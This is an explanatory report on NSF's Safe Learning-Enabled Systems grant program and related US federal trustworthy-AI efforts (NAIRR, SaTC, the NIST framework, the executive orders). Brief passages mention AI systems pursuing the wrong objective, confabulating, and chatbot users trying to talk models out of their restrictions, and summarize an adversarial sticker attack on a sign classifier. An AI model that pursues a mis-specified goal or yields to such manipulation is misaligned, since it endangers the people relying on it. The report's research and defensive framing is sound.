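# NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program and US federal research on trustworthy AI

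## What the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program funded

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) was a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant program that funded research on how to build machine-learning systems whose safety is supported by rigorous evidence. A learning-enabled system is any system with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. NSF opened the program in February 2023 with two private partners: Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money Open Philanthropy directs. The program was part of a wider federal effort on "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is reliable, safe, secure, explainable, privacy-protecting and fair.

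NSF funds research by outsiders, mostly at universities. "We don't have in-house researchers that are doing this work," Michael Littman, then a division director at the agency, told a conference audience, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The agency awards funding mainly through solicitations, which are formal calls for proposals that set a program's scope, budget, deadlines and review criteria. NSF's own budget is set by fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. Each year the president sends Congress a budget request. For FY 2024, the White House asked for $11.3 billion for NSF, 18.6 percent above the 2023 level. Congress then sets the actual amount in an appropriation, so NSF describes the sums it announces in advance as "subject to the availability of funds."

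### The call for proposals

NSF opened the program with solicitation NSF 23-562, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It planned to spend $20 million, half in FY 2023 and half in FY 2024, on about nine awards a year. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over as many as three years, and Synergy projects up to $1.5 million over as many as four. Synergy projects also had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, and NSF would return proposals without a plan for them unreviewed. The agency expected to make at most five Foundation and four Synergy awards at each deadline, which would total $10 million if every project received the maximum.

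Every proposal needed four separate sections:

- Components: a description of the system's parts, with reasons why the learned ones suit it.
- Rationale: a plain-language account of what "end-to-end" safety means for this system, in mathematical or empirical terms, and why the property is critical. End-to-end safety is a property of the whole system in operation, as opposed to one learned component.
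- Safety Plan: the assumptions about the environment under which the property holds, and automated or partly automated techniques for establishing how far the system has it.
- Validation: a plan to check those techniques through rigorous simulation, prototypes and integration with real systems, which could be scaled-down ones.

The Safety Plan shows what the program meant by a guarantee. NSF acknowledged in the solicitation that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". It asked instead for guarantees that hold in realistic but suitably pessimistic environments, and for monitoring to catch whatever the designers had failed to foresee. Applicants had to write down their assumptions because the guarantees depended on them.

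NSF also said it would consider SLES a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in an unpredictable environment, and could support the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise specification. This is a demanding test because it concerns what developers can do rather than what grantees publish. NSF set no deadline or numerical target, so it is hard to say when the program would have failed.

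NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, and it refused proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but accuracy is an average over a fixed test set and does not show where the remaining errors fall. If a pedestrian detector improves from 98 to 99 percent on photographs taken mostly in daylight, its developers have halved the errors on those photographs but learned almost nothing about how it performs in fog. NSF similarly noted that a fixed test set gives limited assurance once a system meets conditions without precedent. It also wanted researchers to address silent failures, such as a model that reports unjustified confidence on unfamiliar inputs or competently pursues the wrong objective.

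There is also an economic argument for public funding of safety research, which has fewer sponsors than research on accuracy. SLES investigators and other researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, and their *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) cites the difficulty of making money from safety as one reason why industry gives it lower priority and public funders should support it.

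### What the partners paid for

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to distribute to research projects, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The solicitation names both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners, but they probably made a single contribution, because Good Ventures supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs and no second payment by either is known. If so, the partners covered a quarter of the planned $20 million.

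Under the solicitation, NSF alone ran the peer review and made the awards. Its partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could observe the review and see the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. After the awards, NSF would share information from the grantees' annual and final reports with the partners. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

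These terms protected NSF from the suspicion that a donor with strong views about AI risk was choosing the winners. They did not rule out influence over the program's subject, since NSF said its objective built on the joint goals of all three organisations. Other partnerships have shared more of the selection work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, panelists at a September 2025 meeting of NSF officials and foundations partly credited a shared review process for the success of a wildfire research program that NSF runs with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. The foundations at that meeting also said NSF's peer review was among the things they most valued about the agency.

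### The first eleven projects

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, two more than it had planned for the year. The average project received just under $1 million. NSF started about 500 new AI projects in FY 2023 and spent over $800 million on AI that year, so the round equaled little more than 1 percent of a year's AI spending. A second round followed the January 2024 deadline.

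| Institutions | Subject | What the researchers proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Generative AI | Mathematical theory of checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT |
| UCLA; Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Generative AI | Algorithms to verify and enforce safety constraints on generated sequences |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Machine learning in general | Detection of inputs that lie outside the normal data |
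| Princeton | Robots and self-driving cars | A supervisor that watches the system and intervenes when needed |
| Virginia Tech; UC Berkeley | Power systems | Learned decision-making, stress-tested on rare events |
| Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Reinforcement learning | Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and reward |
| Pennsylvania | Household robots | Reinforcement learning from logical specifications |
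| Pennsylvania; UC Berkeley | Legged robots | A loop between design before deployment and adaptation after it |
| Illinois Urbana-Champaign; South Carolina | Cars and drones | Switching between a learned controller and a high-assurance one |
| Virginia | Self-driving cars | Rare but realistic scenarios that make driving software fail |
| Nebraska–Lincoln; Augusta | Autonomous vehicles | Yes-or-no and numerical assessments of whole-system safety |

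Two of the eleven projects concern generative AI. Eight concern autonomous or control systems, if one counts the Michigan-led work on reinforcement learning, and the Wisconsin project applies to machine learning in general. The solicitation was much broader. NSF named healthcare, criminal justice and finance as possible domains, and invited work on inspecting the internal logic of trained models. None of its summaries of the funded projects is mainly about any of these topics.

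The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* helps explain the imbalance. It says that autonomous systems were the catalyst for the program and that most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems, in which software runs physical machinery. SLES required a precise safety property in every proposal, so it was bound to favor researchers in these fields, who already had definitions of safety they could use. An engineer can define a set of safe states for a drone (it does not hit the ceiling) and try to prove that the drone never leaves the set. The workshop participants found that safety is no less important for a chatbot, but is less well defined and depends more on context.

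Even the control researchers used "end-to-end" in different ways. The Nebraska and Augusta team used it for the whole machine. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a new logical language for stating requirements under uncertainty, with tests on small autonomous cars. Augusta's part of the award was $270,913 over three years. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reports that Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who held a Foundation award, applied the term to the cycle of designing and deploying a system. Their robot trains on the hazards its designers can foresee, meets others in the field, and sends back data for the next round of design. They also wanted a quantitative theory of which data teach safety, since a four-legged robot learns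 far more from one slip on a patch of oil than from an hour on flat ground. Matni said he was "okay with losing a few robots," which is reasonable in search-and-rescue research but would not be on a public road.

The Illinois and South Carolina project dealt more directly with failures during operation. Taylor Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, described an architecture that transfers control between a high-performance learned component and a high-assurance alternative. The team spent its first year planning and hoped to be experimenting with electric cars and quadrotors by the third. The Michigan-led project had a longer schedule. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists dates of October 2023 to September 2027 and $750,000 for that university's part alone.

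### A guarantee worked through

The program funded a University of Pennsylvania Synergy project on a robot that does kitchen work, titled "Specification-guided Perception-enabled Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning", or SpecsRL. Rajeev Alur led the team, with Osbert Bastani, Dinesh Jayaraman and Eric Wong. In reinforcement learning, a designer normally assigns numerical rewards to outcomes, which takes expertise and is prone to error. The Penn researchers wanted users to specify in logic what they want. Penn's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* gives the example "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)".

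Mallon's companion article, which has the same title, lists five parts of the plan. The team would develop the specification language, with pictures to show the robot what "spill" looks like; develop methods for telling the robot how uncertain it is; add monitoring so it can check its work as it goes; run stress tests to make it fail in the laboratory; and carry out a final evaluation in simulation and in a mock kitchen. Work began in October 2023, the same month President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

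"Conformal" refers to conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds a model's error without knowledge of the model's inner workings. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains its use for autonomous systems. Pappas, of Penn's other SLES project, is a coauthor.

In an invented example similar to the Penn kitchen, a robot pours water into a pot, and its camera software estimates where the center of the pot is. The estimate is always off by some distance. The engineers collect 99 calibration cases in which they know the true position, and record the distance between the estimate and the true position as the error score for each case. They then decide to tolerate a failure rate of 10 percent. With K calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate of δ, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank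 (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, which in this example is 12 millimeters.

The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 90 percent, that the estimate on the next pour will be off by at most 12 millimeters. This holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places lie at or below the threshold. The argument doesn't depend on the neural network or on the shape of the error distribution. The robot can now aim so that the water lands in the pot as long as the true center is within 12 millimeters of the estimate.

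Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach two places it could locate only through noisy sensors. They aimed to keep the sensor error below the threshold 95 percent of the time. Over 500 repetitions, it stayed below the threshold 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 percent of the time with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases, respectively.

However, the 90 percent guarantee is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the calibration data. For one particular set of 99 calibration cases, the true rate may be higher or lower. The formula that Lindemann and colleagues give implies a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The misses could also all involve one kind of object, such as shiny steel pots. Stricter guarantees need far more data. Limiting misses to 10 percent requires at least 9 calibration cases, limiting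 them to one in a thousand requires at least 999, and limiting them to one in a million requires at least 999,999.

A larger problem is that conditions may change when the robot leaves the laboratory. Suppose the engineers calibrated it in a bright mock kitchen and a customer uses it in a dim one, where every error doubles. The 12-millimeter threshold now covers only the cases that would have been off by 6 millimeters or less in the laboratory, which might be half of them. The new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the proof does not apply, and the engineers cannot detect this from the calibration data.

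Researchers have measured such failures outside robotics. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee held on medical images that matched the calibration data but failed on images from a different setting. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) covers eight supply-chain prediction tasks, all affected by the disruption of early 2020. The share of cases within the promised limits fell by less than 1 percent on some tasks and by more than 70 percent on others. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight, but their results were almost no help in predicting how badly each guarantee would fail, so a monitor that only reports a change in conditions is of limited use.

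Systems that keep learning add a difficulty, because a change to the controller can alter the errors it later meets. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a case in which engineers update the safety margins, the machines then move differently, and the original guarantee may no longer hold. Littman told Federal News Network that the program's goal was software that stays safe as it continues to adapt to its data. As one partial remedy, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, combine a generative model of the environment with a robust form of conformal prediction, which allows for a gap between the model's data and reality. They show safe planning under several kinds of shift in a simulator. Robust methods of this type must still assume a limit on how large that gap can be.

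SpecsRL had not reached this stage by the February 2025 workshop, about sixteen months after it began. *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* (Jayaraman, 2025) presented a method in which a human teacher draws a task as a graph of landmarks and illustrates each one with images. The learner chose its own path through the graph and stacked blocks with a 95 percent success rate. On mazes with several possible routes, it succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time, and no other method worked stably. These figures measure how often the robot finishes the task and do not bound how often it does harm. Jayaraman listed safety constraints, online safety interventions, stress testing and real robots as future work.

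## How the program compares with NSF's other AI programs

Nearly all of NSF's AI money went to programs other than SLES, and three of those also dealt with trustworthy AI. The National AI Research Institutes are multi-year research centers. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power and data. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is a long-running program for research on cybersecurity and privacy. NSF ran SLES separately from all three, though their subjects partly overlapped with it.

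### The National AI Research Institutes

Congress called for the institutes in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and put NSF in the lead. The act requires institutes to form partnerships of public and private organizations, involve several universities, help train an AI workforce, and address the safety, security, ethical, and societal implications of AI research. Federal agencies had funded 25 institutes by November 2024, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024). The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, estimated federal investment in the institutes at $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, and projected $72.3 million for 2025. The first SLES round was $10.9 million, less than a tenth of the 2023 figure.

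SLES made standard grants, each for one defined project, and brought its grantees together once a year. An institute, by contrast, is an organization with a director, education programs and often corporate sponsors such as Intel, IBM or Google. NSF normally funds it through a cooperative agreement, which keeps the agency involved in the institute's work.

Only a few institutes make safety a main subject. The closest to SLES is probably the AI Institute in Dynamic Systems, led by the University of Washington, which works on safe, real-time learning and control of complex systems. The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, led by the University of Texas at Austin, looks for theories that could make algorithms reliable enough for uses such as self-driving cars. The University of Oklahoma leads an institute on AI for weather and climate. The council uses "trustworthiness" there to mean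 accuracy and reliability, but better accuracy alone would not have qualified a project for SLES.

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) takes a different approach. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the institute's three areas of focus as broader participation in AI design, new technology, and better-informed governance. TRAILS began in May 2023, a little over two months after NSF opened SLES, as one of seven institutes in a round for which NSF announced $140 million. The University of Maryland leads the institute, whose other members are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support it with a $20 million award.

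Suppose a city wants to use drones to deliver medicine. An SLES team would state a property, such as "the drone always stays at least three meters from people", list the wind and light conditions under which it holds, and support it with a proof or test results. A TRAILS team might ask residents which flights they would accept, who should be held responsible for a crash, and how someone could object to a route. The SLES team could fully meet its goal with a three-meter limit that residents find frightening. If the TRAILS team and the residents agreed on ten meters instead, they might have no way to show that the drone keeps to it.

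The TRAILS award alone equals the whole planned budget of SLES and is 13 times the largest grant an SLES team could receive. However, the award also pays for teaching, public engagement and many small grants, so it does not fund the equivalent of 13 large safety projects.

In August 2026, TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five teams in its fourth round of seed funding (Ventsias 2026). The whole round was less than the maximum for a single SLES Foundation grant. TRAILS intends these seed grants, of $40,000 to $160,000 each, to produce preliminary results that researchers can use to compete for larger sums elsewhere.

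One of the five projects could almost have been an SLES project. Nan Wu and Peng Wei of George Washington University plan to make drones safer in cities by improving vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. They will test the models in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles. To qualify for SLES, they would also have needed a precise safety property for the whole drone. The other four projects are about people and institutions:

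- why people react differently to the same AI failure, using reports from the AI Incident Database
- a four-course certificate in responsible AI for public health, which students help design
- how people express trust in AI when they answer open-ended survey questions
- how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., turn broad AI principles into practice

TRAILS has kept its original subjects under a new administration but describes its purpose differently. In 2024 the council wrote that TRAILS aimed to shift AI practice from technological innovation toward ethics, human rights and support for "communities whose voices have been marginalized". When it announced seven seed grants in July 2025, TRAILS (2025) said it wanted AI practice that "encourages tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. TRAILS still supports work on participation.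 George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026) describes 11 awards of up to $25,000 each, announced in March 2026, for projects that help communities engage with AI and influence its future.

NSF has also changed how it presents the institutes as a group. In announcing the 2023 round, it spoke of ethical and trustworthy AI and of the technology's "risks and potential harms". The 2025 round was worth $100 million and covered five institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners. Its subjects included mental health, materials discovery and collaboration between people and AI. *NSF Invests $100 Million in National AI Research Institutes* (Waters, 2025) places this round within a White House strategy to keep the US ahead of China, and quotes Brian Stone, then performing the duties of NSF director, on the workforce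 and competitiveness.

Some of the 2025 money went to existing institutes. NSF said IFML would expand generative AI into protein engineering and clinical imaging, and develop ways to handle noisy data and make models more reliable. An institute at the University of Colorado Boulder also entered a new phase, after its AI classroom partners and teaching materials had reached more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators. NSF thus still funds work on reliability to make AI usable in medicine, but without the end-to-end guarantees that SLES required.

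### The NAIRR pilot

An SLES grant paid for a research team, including salaries. The NAIRR pilot gives teams access to supercomputers, cloud computing, datasets and AI models. The two kinds of support complement each other, since a team with an SLES grant might need thousands of hours of computing to stress-test a driving model, and a team with only a computing allocation still needs money to pay its students.

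NSF launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. Its size is hard to compare with a grant budget because much of the support comes in kind. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and technical support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Each pledge was at least as large as the total funding for SLES.

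The pilot's first call for research projects was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects, 27 of which would use computing systems funded by NSF and eight of which would use the department's. They included work on the safety and security of language models, privacy, deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. The call treated safety more broadly than SLES did. It put more emphasis on language models, which few SLES projects studied, and included security research that SLES excluded. Later calls covered a wider range of subjects.

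The pilot was meant to test the case for a permanent resource. In January 2023 a federal task force had proposed one that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act that year to establish the resource in law. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended, and supporters reintroduced it in 2025. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called instead for a lean and sustainable operation to run NAIRR, and NSF invited proposals for an operations center that would move the resource beyond its pilot.

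By July 2026 NSF was including NAIRR in its plans for other research infrastructure. The Morgridge Institute for Research will build a national "data fabric" to connect data repositories with computing resources, including NAIRR, according to an NSF announcement reprinted by the Center for High Throughput Computing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (CHTC, 2026). In 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs to widen access to computing and data. These are the same kinds of resources that NAIRR provides, but the sums are far below what the task force had in mind.

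### SaTC and the line between safety and security

SaTC funds research on privacy and on protecting computers, networks and their users from attack, drawing on mathematics and the social sciences as well as computer science. Under NSF's 2023 solicitation, its main research grants went up to $1.2 million over four years, close to the SLES maximum of $1.5 million, so the two programs supported teams of similar size. They differed mainly in the cause of the failures they studied. SaTC was broad enough to include the research on adversaries that NSF had excluded from SLES.

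A car's vision model shows the difference. Suppose the car passes 1,000 stop signs, 20 of them in fog, and the model misses two of the foggy signs and none of the others, a failure rate of 0.2 percent. Fog isn't aimed at particular signs, so engineers can estimate how often it occurs, collect more foggy images, and make the car slow down when visibility is poor.

An attacker can choose which inputs to alter. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving vehicle. An image classifier mistook it for a different sign in 84.8 percent of the video frames. If one sign in 1,000 across a city carried such stickers and cars misread those signs 85 percent of the time, the average failure rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, but most cars approaching those signs would be in danger.

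Safety researchers often try to show that the probability of failure stays below some limit, given an assumed mix of conditions. Security researchers ask whether the system withstands every input that an attacker with stated abilities could produce. A system can meet the first standard and fail the second. The conformal guarantee in the Penn kitchen example would not hold against an attacker, who could choose cases unlike those used for calibration.

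In practice the line is hard to hold, for at least four reasons:

- The cause may be invisible to the car. A blurred image could come from fog, mud or a person with a spray can, and the car should slow down in each case.
- Safety researchers use an attacker's methods. The University of Virginia's SLES project looked for realistic ways to make driving software fail, much as a hostile tester would.
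- Attackers can exploit safety features. If a car hands control to a cautious backup system whenever its camera looks unreliable, someone who can disturb the camera can force it to slow down or stop in traffic.
- Some systems meet adversaries in ordinary use. Users of a public chatbot regularly try to talk it out of its restrictions, so a safety constraint that holds only for cooperative users is not worth much.

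The exclusion therefore made more sense for drones and power grids than for the two SLES projects on generative AI. It kept a $20 million program from duplicating an established one, but it also made it harder to propose research that treats the two causes together. A team that wanted to prove that a car has one property under both fog and stickers would have had to leave the stickers out of an SLES proposal or recast the work as security research for SaTC.

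NSF replaced SaTC's solicitation in late 2024 with one called Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, or SaTC 2.0. Cybersecurity remains a federal research priority, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) particularly emphasizes secure and resilient AI. However, the supplement does not name SaTC 2.0 or any other program when describing the council's cybersecurity priorities, so it does not establish the program's status.

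### How the government sorted these programs

The National Science and Technology Council's earlier supplement, for the FY 2025 budget, did list programs by name. *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024) is 58 pages long and groups many agencies' research programs under shared priorities, and a program can appear under several of them. The table gives the most relevant headings from November 2024 and the closest match for each in the May 2026 supplement.

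| Program | Heading in November 2024 | Closest heading in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SLES | Digital health: privacy-preserving methods | None |
| SaTC | Safety and security of AI systems; cybersecurity | Security and resilience of AI systems; cybersecurity and privacy |
| AI institutes as a group | Fundamental and responsible AI research | Next-generation AI research |
| TRAILS | Ethical, legal and societal implications of AI | None |
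| NAIRR pilot | Shared datasets and environments | Datasets, testbeds and training resources |

The council lists 17 programs under the 2024 heading "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems". They include SaTC, an AI institute on cyberthreats, and a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that helps machines respond to events their designers did not predict. SLES is not among them. It appears once in the document, on page 57, in a list of programs meant to increase trust in digital health technologies through privacy-preserving methods. The entry's full description is "Enhances the safety of AI systems."

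This is a strange place for SLES, which was not a privacy program and had no project mainly about healthcare among its first eleven. The council had another suitable heading in the cybersecurity chapter, where it calls for AI that is "verifiably safe, secure, and resilient". It lists ten programs there, including NSF's Regional Innovation Engines, which support regional economies, but not SLES or SaTC.

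SLES was most likely left out because the list was compiled carelessly. The council's entry for an Air Force project on navigation signals repeats the description of an Army project on autonomous Apache helicopters, and a committee on emerging biotechnologies appears under AI safety. The list is therefore weak evidence of how much officials valued SLES. It does suggest the program was easy to overlook, since a congressional aide who turned to the AI safety heading would have found SaTC but not SLES, the NSF program created for AI safety.

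The headings changed in 2026. The title of the AI security heading no longer includes "safety", but the council lists research there on making AI systems interpretable and controllable, along with defenses against attack. The heading therefore covers research that NSF had divided between SLES and SaTC. Safety still has a heading in the chapter on networked physical systems, which also gives priority to "assured autonomy", and most of the first SLES projects would fit there. The new AI chapter has no counterpart to the heading on ethical, legal and societal implications, where the council had placed TRAILS. TRAILS announced its fourth round of grants three months later.

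## The NIST risk framework and the 2023 executive order

Two other federal initiatives of 2023 influenced how agencies and companies approach trustworthy AI, though neither awarded grants itself. In January, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), and in October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

### What the framework contains

Congress called for both the framework and the AI institutes in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST developed the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST describes it as voluntary on its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

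NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST warns that these can conflict, for example when a technique that protects privacy makes a model less accurate.

The framework then divides the work of an organization into four functions:

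- Govern: write policies, assign responsibility and decide how much risk to accept. This function runs through the other three.
- Map: describe the system, the setting in which it will operate and the people it could affect.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: rank the risks, respond to them and decide whether to deploy the system at all.

NIST takes its definition of safety from an international standard, which defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". SLES applicants similarly had to state the conditions under which their safety property held. This similarity is not evidence of a link between the framework and the SLES solicitation. NSF posted the solicitation on February 27, 2023, a month after NIST released the framework, but did not cite NIST or the framework in it. Engineers had used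 words such as "safe", "robust" and "reliable" long before either document.

### One SLES project in the four functions

The University of Virginia's SLES project looked for rare but realistic scenarios that make driving software fail. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to use such methods while following the framework. (The company and its figures are invented.)

Under the Govern function, the company decides what rate of failure it will tolerate and names a manager who can keep the cars off the road. The Virginia researchers cannot make these decisions for the company, and NIST doesn't, since the framework sets no level of acceptable risk.

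Under Map, the company lists the streets, speeds and weather its cars will meet. The research can help because an automated search may find combinations the engineers left off their list, such as a low sun behind a child stepping out from a parked van.

The research helps most with the Measure function. The company simulates 2,000 scenes of this kind, and the software fails to brake in 12 of them, or 0.6 percent. The company estimates from its driving logs that a car meets such a scene once every 50,000 miles. If the simulated scenes are typical of real ones, the software will fail about once every 8.3 million miles, or slightly more than once a year for a fleet that drives 10 million miles annually. But a stress test usually selects the hardest scenes, which would make this estimate too high. The company therefore needs to know how the method chose its scenes as well as how many the software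 failed.

The engineers retrain the software and test it on 2,000 new scenes, and it brakes in all of them. It could still have a true failure rate of 0.15 percent, which would mean a failure in the fleet roughly every three years. Software with that failure rate would pass 2,000 scenes in a row about one time in 20.

Under Manage, the company decides whether that is good enough. It could deploy the cars, keep them parked when the sun is low, or wait for more tests. It also needs a procedure for withdrawing the fleet after a crash. SLES research could supply some of the tools for this, such as Princeton's proposed supervisor, but the company must still decide when to use them. An organization could complete all four functions using poor tests, because the framework does not require evidence as rigorous as SLES demanded.

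### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. He gave agencies across the government dozens of tasks, most with deadlines. The table lists the main ones for NSF and NIST.

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Launch a NAIRR pilot | January 28, 2024 | Launched January 24, 2024 |
| NSF | Fund a research network on privacy, with the Department of Energy | February 27, 2024 | Announced February 2024 |
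| NSF | Fund a Regional Innovation Engine that prioritizes AI | March 28, 2024 | Ten engines announced January 2024, including one that uses AI in regenerative medicine |
| NSF | Establish at least four more AI institutes | April 22, 2025 | Two for astronomy announced September 2024; order revoked before the deadline |
| NIST | Write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | July 26, 2024 | Published July 26, 2024 |
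| NIST | Write guidelines for testing AI, especially the most powerful models | July 26, 2024 | Draft on misuse July 2024; second draft January 2025 |
| NIST | Write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical way to protect personal data | October 29, 2024 | Draft December 2023; final version March 2025 |

NIST's companion for generative AI is a profile, a version of the framework adapted to one technology or setting. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with chemical or biological weapons, leaks of personal data, and "confabulation", in which a model confidently gives false information. NIST suggests more than 200 actions to address these risks and sorts them by the framework's four functions. Confabulation is close to the unjustified confidence that NSF had asked SLES researchers to address. Some of the other risks, such as intellectual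 property violations, have little to do with SLES.

NSF had opened SLES eight months before the order, and none of the order's instructions to NSF concerned the program. NSF announced the first awards on October 31, 2023, the day after Biden signed the order, but no known source shows that it timed the announcement to coincide with the signing. The date also fits NSF's usual schedule, since the agency aims to give applicants a decision within six months and the first deadline had been May 26. Arizona State and the University of Pennsylvania both date their projects from October 2023, so NSF had probably chosen the winners before Biden signed the order.

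### What ended with the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions to the agencies. NSF no longer had to establish four institutes by April, and NIST no longer had to finish its testing guidelines. The revocation also ended the order's best-known requirement, that companies training the largest models report their plans and safety test results to the government.

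Some of the work under the executive order continued after it was revoked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) responds to NIST's request for comments on the second draft of its misuse guidelines, which the order had called for. The response is dated March 14, almost two months after the revocation. NIST also published its final guidelines on differential privacy that month.

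Other programs had a separate legal or financial basis:

- The AI RMF and the AI institutes rest on the 2020 act. NIST still offers the generative AI profile, although it wrote the profile in response to the order.
- The act also provided for the task force that studied a national AI research resource, as the House Science Committee (2026) notes. NSF kept the pilot going with its own funds and contributions from its partners. Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reports that UC San Diego and UT Austin will jointly operate a center for the resource.
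- The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to carry out its tasks under the order. The department later turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) presented as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI.
- NSF made the SLES awards under its general power to fund research, with money from Congress and its private partners.

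CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### The AI Action Plan and the framework's revision

Trump's January 2025 order also called for a plan, which the White House published as *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. This instruction most clearly applies to a part of the Govern function that asks organizations to prioritize diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce. It does not cover the framework's definition of safety or the tests under Measure, though NIST could change more than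 the White House requested.

NIST says it is revising version 1.0 but has not published a replacement. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which it updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework under its original name.

NIST has continued to write guidance in the meantime. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, but Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that this builds on NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure, which would guide operators toward specific practices. If NIST completes the profile, it could help the SLES researchers who work on power systems.

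### The research program in the plan

The White House plan also calls for a research program, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control, and robustness against adversaries. According to the plan, as quoted by the trade publication Breaking Defense, technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

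DARPA and NSF announced the launch of this program, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026. Its guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 research challenges that draw on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. SLES investigators had made a similar argument about safety research in general.

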